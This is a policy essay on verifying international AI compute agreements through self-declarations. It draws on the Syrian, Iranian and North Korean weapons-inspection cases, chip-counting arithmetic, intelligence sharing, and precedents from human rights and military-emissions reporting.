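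Inspectors soon doubted the rest, and in April 2014 the OPCW formed a special team to pursue the gaps. The OPCW's *Declaration Assessment Team* recounts that Syria, when questioned by the team, admitted to another production facility, four more research sites, research on five undeclared agents and several thousand undeclared munitions. Progress then stalled. Before President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the UN counted 17 of the team's 24 issues as unresolved. The OPCW (2026) later counted 19 of 26 as unresolved, so the number resolved was still seven. The OPCW (2025) reported that information from other governments suggested Syria might have more than 100 further locations.

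An OPCW team found the physical proof in May 2026, when it searched undeclared sites with the new government's help. In *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, Abdulghany lists more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for the nerve agent sarin, and mixing equipment. Some of the rockets were the type that carried chemicals into Ghouta, near Damascus, in August 2013. Abdulghany calls the 2013 declaration "a deliberate fraud".

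At the Security Council that June, according to the UN, Britain's delegate said the find was further proof that Assad had tried to deceive the world. Russia's delegate accused the OPCW of assigning blame before it had investigated properly. They were mainly arguing about responsibility and intent. If the bombs were in Syria in 2013, the declaration was false even if the people who wrote it didn't know about them. The documents that inspectors found with the weapons may show who did know.

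Syria's new government stood to gain more than it lost by correcting the record. Its predecessor would take the blame, and it could regain the rights that the convention's members had suspended in 2021. According to the UN's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026), Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW's Executive Council restored its rights in July. In August, inspectors confirmed that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014, as Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) also reports.

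Even so, the record may never be complete. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that "a 100-percent accurate declaration" is possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) notes that the old government also failed to report nuclear material.

### The finding against Iran

An opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear program in 2002. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed: inspections, a finding that Iran had broken its obligations, UN sanctions, and a 2015 deal that limited the program in exchange for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018.

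The later dispute was about what remained of the old program. Inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at sites Iran had never declared. The IAEA's director general concluded that three of these sites had belonged to a structured program that ran until the early 2000s, and that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities there. Iran insisted it had declared everything. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board adopted a resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which found that Iran's repeated failures since 2019 to cooperate over the undeclared material amounted to non-compliance.

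The Board found that the IAEA was "not able to verify" that Iran had diverted no material to weapons. It did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Inspectors couldn't tell whether Iran had used up the missing material, mixed it with declared stock or kept it hidden, but the Board could reach a procedural finding without knowing which.

DW reported that Iran responded by announcing a new enrichment site and better centrifuges at its Fordow plant. The next day, 13 June, the director general informed the Board and the Security Council of a military operation against Iran, according to the IAEA's September report, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which has the same title as the resolution. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. It later let inspectors visit some undamaged sites but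 not the bombed ones.

UN sanctions returned later in 2025. *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) reports that Iran cancelled an agreement on resuming safeguards at the bombed sites when the Board passed another resolution that November. When the Board adopted *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (IAEA, 2026) on 10 June 2026, inspectors had been unable for about a year to verify even Iran's declared highly enriched uranium.

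On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) judges Security Council action unlikely, because Russia and China oppose the decision and can veto any response. In November Iran was still refusing access to the bombed sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) by Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

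### A record without consequences

One objection is that documenting a violation achieves little if nobody acts on it. Wasil and colleagues stress that the IAEA itself has no authority to punish violations.

Syria's case supports the objection. Inspectors had been recording gaps in its declaration for three years when chemical bombs fell on Khan Sheikhoun in 2017. According to the UN, the American delegate told the Security Council in September 2026 that the bombs Syria was now destroying were similar to the ones used there. The delegate also linked the 2021 suspension of Syria's rights to the use of chemical weapons. That suspension, the clearest formal penalty, came late and seems to have been more for the attacks than for the false declaration.

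Syria's 2013 declaration still had some value. It led to the destruction of the 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons that Syria did declare. It also gave inspectors claims to check, so they already had a list of open questions when a cooperative government came to power. But that list didn't help the people attacked with sarin in Khan Sheikhoun in 2017, and the parties to an AI agreement might have much less than twelve years to wait for that kind of cooperation.

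In Iran's case the consequences depended heavily on politics. After the Board reported Iran in 2006, the Security Council passed several rounds of sanctions. After a similar report in 2026, the Council was too divided to act. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face this problem from the start, because both have a veto. B would have to rely on its own responses and those of its allies, such as cutting off chip exports or suspending its own reports. Evidence of a breach might persuade other chip-making countries to join in where suspicion alone often can't.

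Weak consequences also remove the reason to confess. If B and its friends can impose a penalty of only 50, and the chance of discovery is 30%, A's expected loss from staying silent is 15, less than the 20 it would lose by confessing. The remaining benefit of documenting a violation is that B learns A's other figures may be wrong too, which has some value if B was inclined to believe them.

### Grounds for force

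Iran also illustrates the opposite worry, that a documented violation can help justify the use of force. The Board adopted its finding on 12 June 2025, and the bombing began the next day. The finding can hardly have caused the attack, since an operation on that scale takes far longer than a day to prepare. The Board had also expressly supported a diplomatic solution. But the finding may have made the attack easier to defend.

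If governments come to expect such attacks, they will have less reason to confess. A state that thinks an admission could lead to an airstrike faces a penalty far above 20, and may decide to risk being caught instead. The attack also worsened the record, because inspectors lost access to material they had previously been able to check.

The threat of force had a different effect on Syria in 2013. Assad's government made its first declaration, and the declared chemicals left the country within a year. But the declaration was incomplete, and the government kept some of its chemicals after giving up enough to avoid the airstrikes.

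If A and B both have nuclear weapons, it would be extremely dangerous for either to bomb the other's data centers over a missing line in a report. A small state in the same agreement would have more to fear. Suppose one of its cloud companies loses track of 2,000 chips after a merger, so the government's declaration omits them. A hostile neighbor could present the error as proof of a secret weapons program, which the small state would struggle to disprove. The Board's wording on Iran offers some protection, because it separated what inspectors had established from what they couldn't rule out. But that protects the small state only if other governments read the finding carefully enough to notice the distinction.

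## How declarations give intelligence agencies a baseline

Before B can show anyone that A left the warehouse out of its declaration, B has to find the warehouse. That is mostly a job for intelligence agencies, which use what treaties call national technical means (a state's own tools for monitoring others, such as satellites and signals interception). A's declaration can help B's agencies even if some of it is false, because it gives them claims to compare with everything else they collect.

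In *Verifying Baseline Declarations of Nuclear Warheads and Materials* (2014), the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit in Washington, describes a baseline declaration as an initial statement of a state's warheads and nuclear materials "against which other information may be compared". A first version could consist of three totals, for warheads, highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium. NTI would prefer a full and detailed inventory with strict checks, but it also sees value in narrower declarations as a first step for states with little experience of verification. It sees some value even in informal, unverified declarations, because they help show whether a state's figures stay consistent over time.

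### Claims that have to agree

A declaration that lists chips, sites and training runs contains many claims that have to be consistent with each other. Suppose country A reports a site with 50,000 chips and a training run there that used 40,000 of them for four months. The run can't have used more chips than the site holds, and the site can't hold more than A's declared national total. Chip makers' sales records should show at least that total going to A. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the site needs about 70 megawatts at full load. If country B's satellites and A's grid records suggest 140 megawatts, then either half the load comes from something other than AI chips or the declared number is wrong. B may be able to find out which is true from an engineer who used to work there.

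An accurate report passes these comparisons without any effort from A, but to protect a false one, A has to keep several other kinds of record consistent with it, including some that foreigners hold. Suppose satellites, trade records and informants each have a 15% chance of exposing a hidden cluster. If those chances are independent, the chance that at least one source exposes it is 39%. In the earlier example of confession, A should admit an omission once the chance of discovery passes 20%, and two independent sources would be enough to pass that threshold. In practice the sources are rarely independent, because a government careful enough to fool the satellites will probably be careful about its staff too, so the real figure is between 15% and 39%. A can also look for a way of cheating that few of these sources cover, so a system's weakest check still matters a lot.

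The declaration also narrows the search. Say B's satellites find 40 buildings in A with enough power and cooling for 10,000 chips. A's declaration accounts for 14 of them, so B's analysts can concentrate on the other 26, some of which will hold no AI chips. The military exemption makes this less useful, because the air base and the warehouse are among the 26 and the declaration doesn't distinguish between them. If A also named the three sites where its defense ministry keeps chips, 23 buildings would remain, and B would have a better reason to ask about each.

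### Counting A's chips

B can also compare totals. Suppose, with rounder figures than before, that B's agencies estimate A has 1,000,000 AI chips, give or take 100,000. Without any reports from A, B can't rule out a military fleet of 1,100,000 chips from this estimate alone, even though that figure would be absurd for a country with large AI companies.

Now suppose A declares 800,000 civilian chips, and B verifies that they exist and do civilian work. Unaccounted compute, the estimated stock minus the declared chips, falls to 200,000 chips, and A's military fleet can't exceed 300,000. If A also reports a total of 150,000 military chips, without saying where they are or what they do, unaccounted compute falls to 50,000, give or take 100,000.

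| What A reports | Unaccounted chips, best estimate | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 | 900,000 to 1,100,000 |
| 800,000 civilian chips | 200,000 | 100,000 to 300,000 |
| 800,000 civilian and 150,000 military chips | 50,000 | 0 to 150,000 |

The last range starts at minus 50,000, and a negative remainder would mean that B had overestimated the stock. The range is therefore consistent with A hiding no chips, but also with A hiding 150,000, as many as in the entire military fleet it declares.

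A's reports lower the estimate of what is unaccounted for but don't change the margin of error, which comes entirely from B's estimate of the stock. If B could narrow that margin to plus or minus 20,000, the remainder would be between 30,000 and 70,000, and A would have a gap to explain. So once A has reported, B may gain more from better figures on chip production and trade than from more detail in A's declaration.

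Repeated declarations help with this, because any mistake in B's original estimate of A's stock affects both years equally and drops out when B compares them. Suppose trade records show that 300,000 more chips reached A in the following year, give or take 20,000, while A's declared total rose by only 200,000. The gap of 100,000 is five times the margin of error. B does have to know how many chips A scrapped, or A could explain the gap by saying that 100,000 had worn out. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. To deal with the problem of scrapped chips, the treaty would count a broken chip as a working one until its technical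 body arranges for someone to certify the chip's destruction.

### Two assumptions behind the count

The ceiling of 300,000 depends on a sound estimate of A's stock. If A's own factories had made 200,000 chips that B didn't know about, A would have 1,200,000, and up to 400,000 could belong to the army. Scher and colleagues think production is fairly easy to track, because Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. But they note that China is developing its own supply chain. American estimates of China's stock will therefore probably become less reliable as that industry grows.

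The count also assumes that the army isn't secretly using any of the declared civilian chips. If it were using one in ten, 80,000 more chips would be in military use, equal to more than half of A's acknowledged military fleet, and the total would still come to 800,000. Only records of use could reveal this. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job run on their chips, with its purpose and the hours it took. They designed the scheme to verify a slowdown in AI research, and they argue that the basic version could not withstand companies with a strong reason to cheat. They think more auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If the same margin applied to A's civilian chips, 48,000 could still be used for something else, and A's government might try harder to deceive than a company would.

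### Where outside estimates go wrong

Self-reports can also correct outsiders' estimates. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate the compute used to train the company's models, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, including some that set new performance records.

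In the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov, an outside estimator, had put the training of an earlier Claude Opus model at roughly the work of 50,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Nesov lowered this to about 25,000 immediately after the disclosure. An intelligence agency that judged A's chip stock partly by the quality of A's models could overestimate that stock in the same way. If its estimate were 50,000 chips too high, none of the unaccounted-for chips in the example would exist, and B might accuse A of hiding them.

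Anthropic also revealed models that outsiders couldn't have assessed from its products. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by the company's chief science officer, included internal data on three unreleased models, from August, September and November, according to 机器之心. The newest scored 186.3 on Anthropic's own capability index, against 179.4 for the best model it had released. A declaration of large training runs would cover such models even if the company never sold them.

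Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports, among other things, how the company divides its compute between uses. These are Anthropic's own figures, and B would have to decide how far to trust them. The company says it plans to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers from inside. A state that wanted others to believe its declaration could arrange similar monitoring of its civilian companies without opening any military site.

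These disclosures make chip counts a less reliable measure of capability. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms, which means training compute alone is not enough to judge what a model can do. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations on a single training run. If Nesov's lower estimate is right and A's chips are about as fast as H100s, the 50,000 chips that B must treat as possible measurement error could train two such models at once. As algorithms improve, the same margin of error can hide a more capable program.

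In the LessWrong thread, backslashN called this really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. That seems to be the right test. Chips also matter after training, because an army that wants to run thousands of copies of a model needs far more chips than one that only wants to own it. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The count is therefore a better guide to the scale on which A's army can use AI than to how good its best model is.

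### North Korea's first declaration

The best-known case of a false declaration that led to its own exposure is North Korea's. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. That May, North Korea gave the IAEA its first declaration of nuclear material, which included about 90 grams of plutonium, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb. It said its scientists had separated the plutonium in a single operation in 1990, using damaged fuel rods from a small reactor at Yongbyon.

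Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant to pick up traces of plutonium, and laboratories abroad analyzed the samples. One plutonium isotope decays into americium at a known rate. Reprocessing removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since then shows when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated several separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The plutonium in the waste also had a different mix of isotopes from the plutonium that North Korea had presented. There had to be more plutonium, but the samples couldn't show whether it was grams or kilograms.

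Waste from the earlier work could have helped settle that. American satellite photographs showed two sites near the plant that looked like waste stores, and signs that North Korea had tried to disguise them. North Korea said they were military sites unconnected to its nuclear program. In February 1993 the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection of both, and North Korea refused. On 22 February the IAEA showed the photographs to its Board of Governors in a closed session, and three days later the Board called on North Korea to let the inspectors in.

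North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the treaty and objected to the IAEA's use of intelligence from a hostile country. On 1 April the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the UN Security Council, which in May asked it to reconsider leaving. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, but still kept inspectors away from the two sites. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence of how the reactor had run. An agreement with the United States that October froze the reactor and the reprocessing plant but postponed the full accounting for years. The agreement broke down from late 2002, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. The IAEA never established how much plutonium North Korea had separated before 1992.

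American satellites had photographed Yongbyon long before North Korea's declaration, but the pictures showed buildings and earthworks, which prove little about plutonium. Inspectors' samples did show plutonium, which North Korea could lawfully have owned if it had reported it. The photographs and samples became evidence of a false report only when compared with North Korea's claim of 90 grams from one operation. Without the safeguards agreement, inspectors wouldn't have been in the plant to take samples.

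The North Korean case gives weaker support for partial declarations. North Korea had to declare all its nuclear material, so calling the two sites military didn't exempt them. Under the agreement between A and B, that answer might well have ended the inquiry. Producing plutonium also leaves physical evidence. NTI describes a method that uses traces in a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium it has ever made. There is no comparable record of the models a chip has trained unless somebody logged the work at the time. The comparison proved that North Korea's report was false, but it didn't stop the country from building a bomb.

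### What agencies could find out unaided

One objection is that well-equipped intelligence agencies would learn nearly as much without any declaration. Scher and colleagues favor declarations, but their estimates give this objection some support. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 are probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. If A's 800,000 civilian chips are at fourteen sites, the average site has about 57,000, and B's agencies probably knew where most of the sites were before A declared them. They could probably find the air base and the warehouse too.

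B can't easily tell from satellite images how many chips are inside a building or what they are doing, though, so the declaration helps more with contents than with locations. Its other weakness is harder to answer, because the exemption leaves out activities inside military facilities, where Scher and colleagues warn that states may be unable to gather intelligence on a rival. B gets the most detail about the sector it could already see best. It can estimate the army's chips only by subtracting the declared chips from its estimate of the total stock, so any errors in that estimate carry over.

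The objection also depends on the state having satellites and a large intelligence service. Most countries have neither, and for them A's declaration might be the main source of information on A's industry. The agreement would determine whether they see it. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the technical body to pass everything it receives to the United States and China, but does not require it to do the same for the other parties.

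### Passing intelligence to inspectors

B's agencies may find the warehouse, but they have no right to enter it. An international inspectorate, which has no spy satellites, may have that right. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, describes the two as complementary because agencies are more flexible and better at finding the first signs of cheating, while other governments accept the inspectorate as legitimate, so it can visit the site and confirm or disprove the allegation. Acton thinks sharing intelligence is critical to effective verification, although it creates risks for both sides. Arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, but it remains controversial. By 2014 it seemed to be getting more common, particularly in the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

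An agency that shares evidence risks revealing its source. A photograph shows how much detail a satellite can pick out, and a list of serial numbers from the warehouse may let A's government work out which of six employees copied it. The agency may therefore hold back its best evidence or blur it until it is unconvincing. The inspectorate risks its reputation for independence, since a state under suspicion can accuse it of working for a foreign power, as North Korea did. It may also receive information that is wrong or that the sender has carefully selected. A declaration reduces these risks a little, because inspectors can ask A about an inconsistency in its own figures without mentioning any intelligence.

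Scher and colleagues cite North Korea as a precedent for sharing intelligence, and their draft treaty provides for it. Each party has 120 days to submit a register of every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, including the location, type and number of the chips, and must update it at least every 90 days. A division of the technical body receives these declarations along with intelligence from the parties. The parties may use their own technical means to check compliance, and may not interfere with one another's means or impede the checks through deliberate concealment. The draft also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, partly because they may know what goes on inside military sites.

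The draft doesn't exempt armed forces. Their larger clusters go on the register like any other, but sensitive sites can have less physical access for foreign inspectors and more automated checks. A and B agreed to much less. If they copied the draft's ban on concealment into their own agreement, it might not help B with the air base, because the ban covers only concealment that impedes checks on compliance, and A has no duty to report the base. They would have to say explicitly that the ban applied to exempted programs.

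The draft may discourage the intelligence sharing it depends on, because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything the body receives, without filtering. The draft also requires the body to protect confidential information, and the commentary says that intelligence services must be confident that the risks to their methods are minimal. But taken literally, the sharing rule would send Beijing a report from an American informant in a Chinese data center. American officials would probably withhold such a report, leaving the technical body with only the material that nobody minded revealing. A workable version would need to separate declarations, which both governments should see, from intelligence, which the country that collected it should control.

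### How fear of espionage shrinks the reports

A state may also refuse to report much, because figures that reassure a rival can help it in other ways. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check a declaration, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of how the chips are connected. The answers could show how quickly a country can mobilize its compute, where its bottlenecks are and which data centers support national security work. Even a narrow series of reports can reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments once analysts combine it with satellite images, hiring and supply records. A state also has to consider what its rival's future AI systems might extract from data the rival has stored.

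Daley argues that these concerns reinforce one another. A state that fears espionage restricts its data, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country cite that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage. Better analysis tools may not help, because a tool that detects more violations also extracts more secrets.

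Daley's historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspections also created opportunities for spying. The two sides never agreed on a number, and other differences remained. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the category that required intrusive checks. A military exemption in an AI agreement could arise in a similar way.

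States can sometimes control the cycle. NTI notes that under the New START treaty the United States and Russia published their totals but kept the inspection data private. Daley suggests designing checks that show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and letting the inspected state audit what the monitors collected. Daley expects this to slow the cycle but not stop it, and regards it as unproven against a determined state.

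A can limit the exposure more easily with a partial declaration, which reports fewer and rougher numbers. A single total of 150,000 military chips doesn't reveal where A's chips are, how they connect or what they do. A could even round the total to the nearest 50,000, so the true figure could be anywhere from 125,000 to 175,000. That would add at most 25,000 to B's margin of error, which is already 100,000 because of the uncertain stock. As long as B's own estimate is that rough, A can keep a good deal of detail secret without making the estimate much less accurate.

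## Whether reporting builds habits of disclosure

B might be more willing to accept rounded totals and missing sites if it expected A's reports to improve. A state that reports its civilian AI every year may get used to disclosure and then find it easier to report its military AI too. That would raise *q*, the chance in the earlier sum of moving from the partial agreement to the full one. With the partial agreement worth 30 and the full one worth 100, each increase of ten percentage points in *q* adds 7 to the value of accepting the partial agreement.

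Whether reporting builds habits of disclosure affects the choice between a partial agreement and holding out for a full one only if holding out has a better than 30% chance of success. If that chance were 35%, for example, the partial agreement would be the better choice only if *q* were above about 7%.

### How a habit might form

A's government needs staff to write to the data centers, check their answers and add up the chips, and an office that has done this five times will do it faster and better. The skill would carry over to military AI, because the army's chips have serial numbers and power bills too. But A's commerce officials probably couldn't enter the air base, so the defense ministry would need its own staff. A large army could train them in a few months if it wanted to, so a lack of staff is unlikely to be the reason its chips are left out of the report.

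Repeated reporting also tests procedures, such as ways to count chips without exposing a company's customers. Many of these procedures would also work for military reporting, since armies and companies can use the same chips. But a company might accept a device that logs every job on its cluster, while an army would suspect that the device was being used for spying.

Each side may also come to expect reports from the other. Suppose A gains 5 a year from B's civilian reports and loses 3 a year, in effort and secrecy, by filing its own. A then has a net gain of 2 for every year the exchange lasts. If A stopped filing, it would get one more report, worth 5, before B stopped too. If A expects the exchange to last five years, it gains 10 by filing and 5 by stopping, so it files. Now suppose A gains 10 a year from B's military reports but loses 9 by filing its own. Over five years A would gain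 5 by filing and 10 by stopping, so it stops. Good experience with civilian reports might persuade A that a military exchange would last longer, but with these numbers A would have to expect it to last more than ten years before filing became the better choice.

Finally, journalists, researchers and members of parliament inside A may come to rely on the yearly figures, and will then complain if the figures are late or wrong. This pressure is the least likely to carry over to military development, because few of these people can find out what the army is doing. Members of parliament who see secret budgets are the main exception.

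### Civilian rules as a testing ground

Trager and colleagues make this argument about AI. They call civilian governance a "testing ground" for processes that states might eventually apply to their armed forces, and they expect experience with technical monitoring to be useful. They also suggest exploring a registry of who owns specialized AI chips, with a unique number for each chip. A registry would probably transfer well to military use, because after a few years A and B would know whether the numbers survived resale and repair, and an army could use the same system.

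Other parts of their scheme would provide less practice. Each state's own regulators would deal with its companies, partly to keep advanced technology from spreading. A full military agreement might need foreign inspectors to enter sensitive buildings in A, but this system could work well for ten years without any doing so. The threat to refuse uncertified states' goods would also be hard to apply to military development, because an army that builds models for its own use has no exports to lose.

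Trager and colleagues themselves expect military AI to need a distinct approach, and the more that approach differs from the civilian one, the less we can learn from a civilian test about what would work for armies. The testing-ground claim is therefore plausible for counting chips, but much weaker for inspection and enforcement.

### Building an incomplete system first

Baker (2023), the lead author of the 2025 verification scheme described earlier, proposes a more deliberate version in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. Under this proposal, states would build an incomplete verification system whose legal powers and precedents would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. A lack of such powers and precedents can delay an agreement even among states that want one. The limited system would also let companies and officials find out what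 inspections cost while the stakes were low.

The evidence comes from nuclear arms control, where all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones. Checks against the spread of nuclear weapons at first covered only research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before they inspected the more important long-range ones. Baker found no known major failures in the strongest system of each type, but some of the weaker systems that came before had missed serious violations.

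However, the IAEA's routine inspections left the most dangerous gap open. They used to concentrate on the facilities that states declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite these inspections, and the shock drove governments to strengthen the system. They already had an inspectorate to strengthen, which supports Baker's advice to build something early.

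Baker traces strong systems back to weak ones, which doesn't show how many weak systems stayed weak. For example, states have exchanged yearly reports under the Biological Weapons Convention since the 1980s without creating an inspectorate. Baker's examples also don't show checks spreading from civilian to military programs. In one, checks spread from reactors to other facilities in states that had given up nuclear weapons, and in the other, they spread from one kind of missile to another.

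The gap in Iraq also differed from the one between A and B. Iraq was already required to declare its nuclear material, and governments had to improve how they checked. A and B would have to change the agreement itself, and A could refuse.

### What human rights reports have changed

Human rights treaties provide a much larger record of states reporting on themselves. A government that ratifies one of the main treaties generally has to report every two to five years to a committee of independent experts, and its officials usually answer the committee's questions in person in Geneva. In *The Proof is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons (2020) read all the state reports under four of these treaties, on civil and political rights, discrimination against women, torture, and children's rights. Their data end in 2011 for torture and 2014 for the rest. They scored each report on how openly the state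 admitted shortcomings, how well it answered the committee's previous recommendations, and whether it included meaningful statistics.

The reports generally improved on all three measures. In 1990, fewer than 10% of the reports on civil and political rights contained statistics. The share rose clearly between about 1995 and 2005 and has varied since. Openness also increased, with a partial exception in later years for reports on civil and political rights and on children's rights. Creamer and Simmons could not tell whether the statistics were accurate, so the reports became fuller but may not have become more accurate.

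Local organizations increasingly sent the committees their own "shadow reports." After Ecuador reported on torture in 2009, a local foundation for victims of violence described ill-treatment in detention that contradicted the government's account, and the committee addressed the discrepancies in its conclusions. Latin American newspapers covered the reviews most in the year they took place, and a year later still covered them more than before the reviews.

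The effect on how governments behave is harder to establish. Creamer and Simmons cite their own earlier studies, which found that states that reported more frequently later discriminated less against women and committed less torture and similar abuse. States that reported started out no better than those that didn't, which counts against the idea that only well-behaved governments report. But the 2020 article doesn't give the size of the improvement or test whether the mechanisms it describes caused it. A government that has decided to reform its prisons might both report more and torture less. The article also cites a study of three wealthy democracies in which officials were generally unwilling to learn much from the process.

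Of the four treaties, the torture convention is the closest to military AI, because it covers police and prisons and so touches on national security. Latin American governments typically sent officials from their defense and interior ministries to answer the committee's questions, so security officials can get used to being questioned by foreigners. But those officials were answering about something the treaty covered, and governments still resisted most on national security and core social values.

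Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America for their closer study partly because it has fairly democratic institutions, active civil society and some press freedom. Shadow reports depend on these conditions and on witnesses. Former prisoners can describe a prison, but few people outside A's air force have seen the cluster at the air base. If A has a free press and B doesn't, domestic pressure to disclose will also fall mainly on A, which may make A's government less willing to start reporting.

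### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil went from showing each other sensitive nuclear sites to inspecting them. In the 1980s both had uranium enrichment plants that were closed to international inspectors, and both refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which they considered discriminatory. *The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Rapprochement* (Carasales, 1995) describes how this changed. Carasales was an Argentine ambassador and relied partly on conversations with the negotiators.

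Argentina and Brazil had long competed for leadership of South America, but they had last fought each other in the 1820s. They settled a dispute over the Paraná River in 1979, and their military presidents signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1980. Civilian presidents then took office, Raúl Alfonsín in Argentina in 1983 and José Sarney in Brazil in 1985. In November 1985 they declared that their nuclear programs were peaceful and set up a joint working group under their foreign ministries.

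Alfonsín and Sarney met four times between December 1986 and November 1988 and visited plants that no international inspector could enter, including the enrichment plants at Pilcaniyeu in Argentina and Iperó in Brazil. In July 1987 they said they intended to end the secrecy around their programs, according to a timeline by Nuclear Engineering International. The Wilson Center reports that before Brazil announced it could enrich uranium, Sarney sent an envoy to Buenos Aires with a letter telling Alfonsín the news.

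The visits were not inspections, and Carasales notes that the words "inspection", "control" and "safeguarding" appeared in none of the documents the two countries signed before 1989. The visits reassured the two governments but not the rest of the world, and by 1990 both governments had accepted that other countries would want verification. That November their new presidents, Carlos Menem and Fernando Collor, agreed on a common system of accounting for nuclear material. A July 1991 treaty banned nuclear weapons in both countries and formally established a joint inspection agency, ABACC. In December the two countries signed an agreement with ABACC and the IAEA that opened all their nuclear activities to international safeguards.

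The agency is still active. *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that the agency carried out 114 inspections in 2020, with Argentine experts inspecting Brazilian sites and vice versa.

Habits did matter among the technical staff. From the mid-1980s a working group met every month, alternating between the two countries, to design the common accounting system. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an ABACC director, told Dunlap that trust began among engineers and technicians and then spread to political leaders. Her fellow director Orpet Peixoto thought the presidents could decide to create the agency only after the technical groups had made the two countries' systems compatible.

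But much else was changing. Carasales cites economic integration, civilian rule, shrinking nuclear budgets and, to a lesser extent, foreign pressure. Argentina's armed forces had also lost much of their influence after losing the South Atlantic war of 1982. Carasales doubts that rivals can build confidence about nuclear programs while almost everything else in their relationship points to conflict. The two countries may also have had less to hide than A and B, since Carasales maintains that neither ever started a nuclear weapons program.

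Argentina and Brazil's early safeguards count against the habit argument. Both countries accepted international safeguards on nuclear plants built with foreign help but kept the plants they had developed themselves closed to inspectors, which resembles the partial agreement between A and B. The safeguards didn't spread to the other plants until relations between the two countries improved.

### Military emissions

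Climate reporting has gone on long enough to test whether disclosure spreads from civilian to military activity by itself. Under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, industrialized countries must file an inventory of their greenhouse gas emissions every year, and other countries are supposed to report every two years. In 1997 American negotiators won an exemption for armed forces under the Kyoto Protocol. The Conversation's *How the world's militaries hide their huge carbon emissions* reports that John Kerry praised this in the Senate as "a terrific job". The 2015 Paris Agreement removed the exemption but left military reporting voluntary.

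A government that wants to report can easily do so on the existing forms. *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025), a briefing by the British charity the Conflict and Environment Observatory (CEOBS), lists two categories for military fuel, stationary and mobile, and another for certain military gases. Yet only six countries' military data scored even "fair" for accessibility in the charity's analysis of the 2025 inventories.

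Armed forces produce an estimated 5.5% of the world's emissions, compared with about 3% for shipping. The military figure is uncertain because official data are sparse. *Military spending and emissions are rising but reporting is getting worse* (Alexander, 2025) describes what the three largest military spenders reported in the 2025 round, which covered emissions in 2023. The United States filed no inventory. China's latest figures were for 2021, and it listed the category that includes military fuel as "not occurring". Russia combined military emissions with those from other sources. Its combined figure fell from 40 million tonnes in 2020 to 15 million in 2022, the year it launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and rose to 42 million in 2023.

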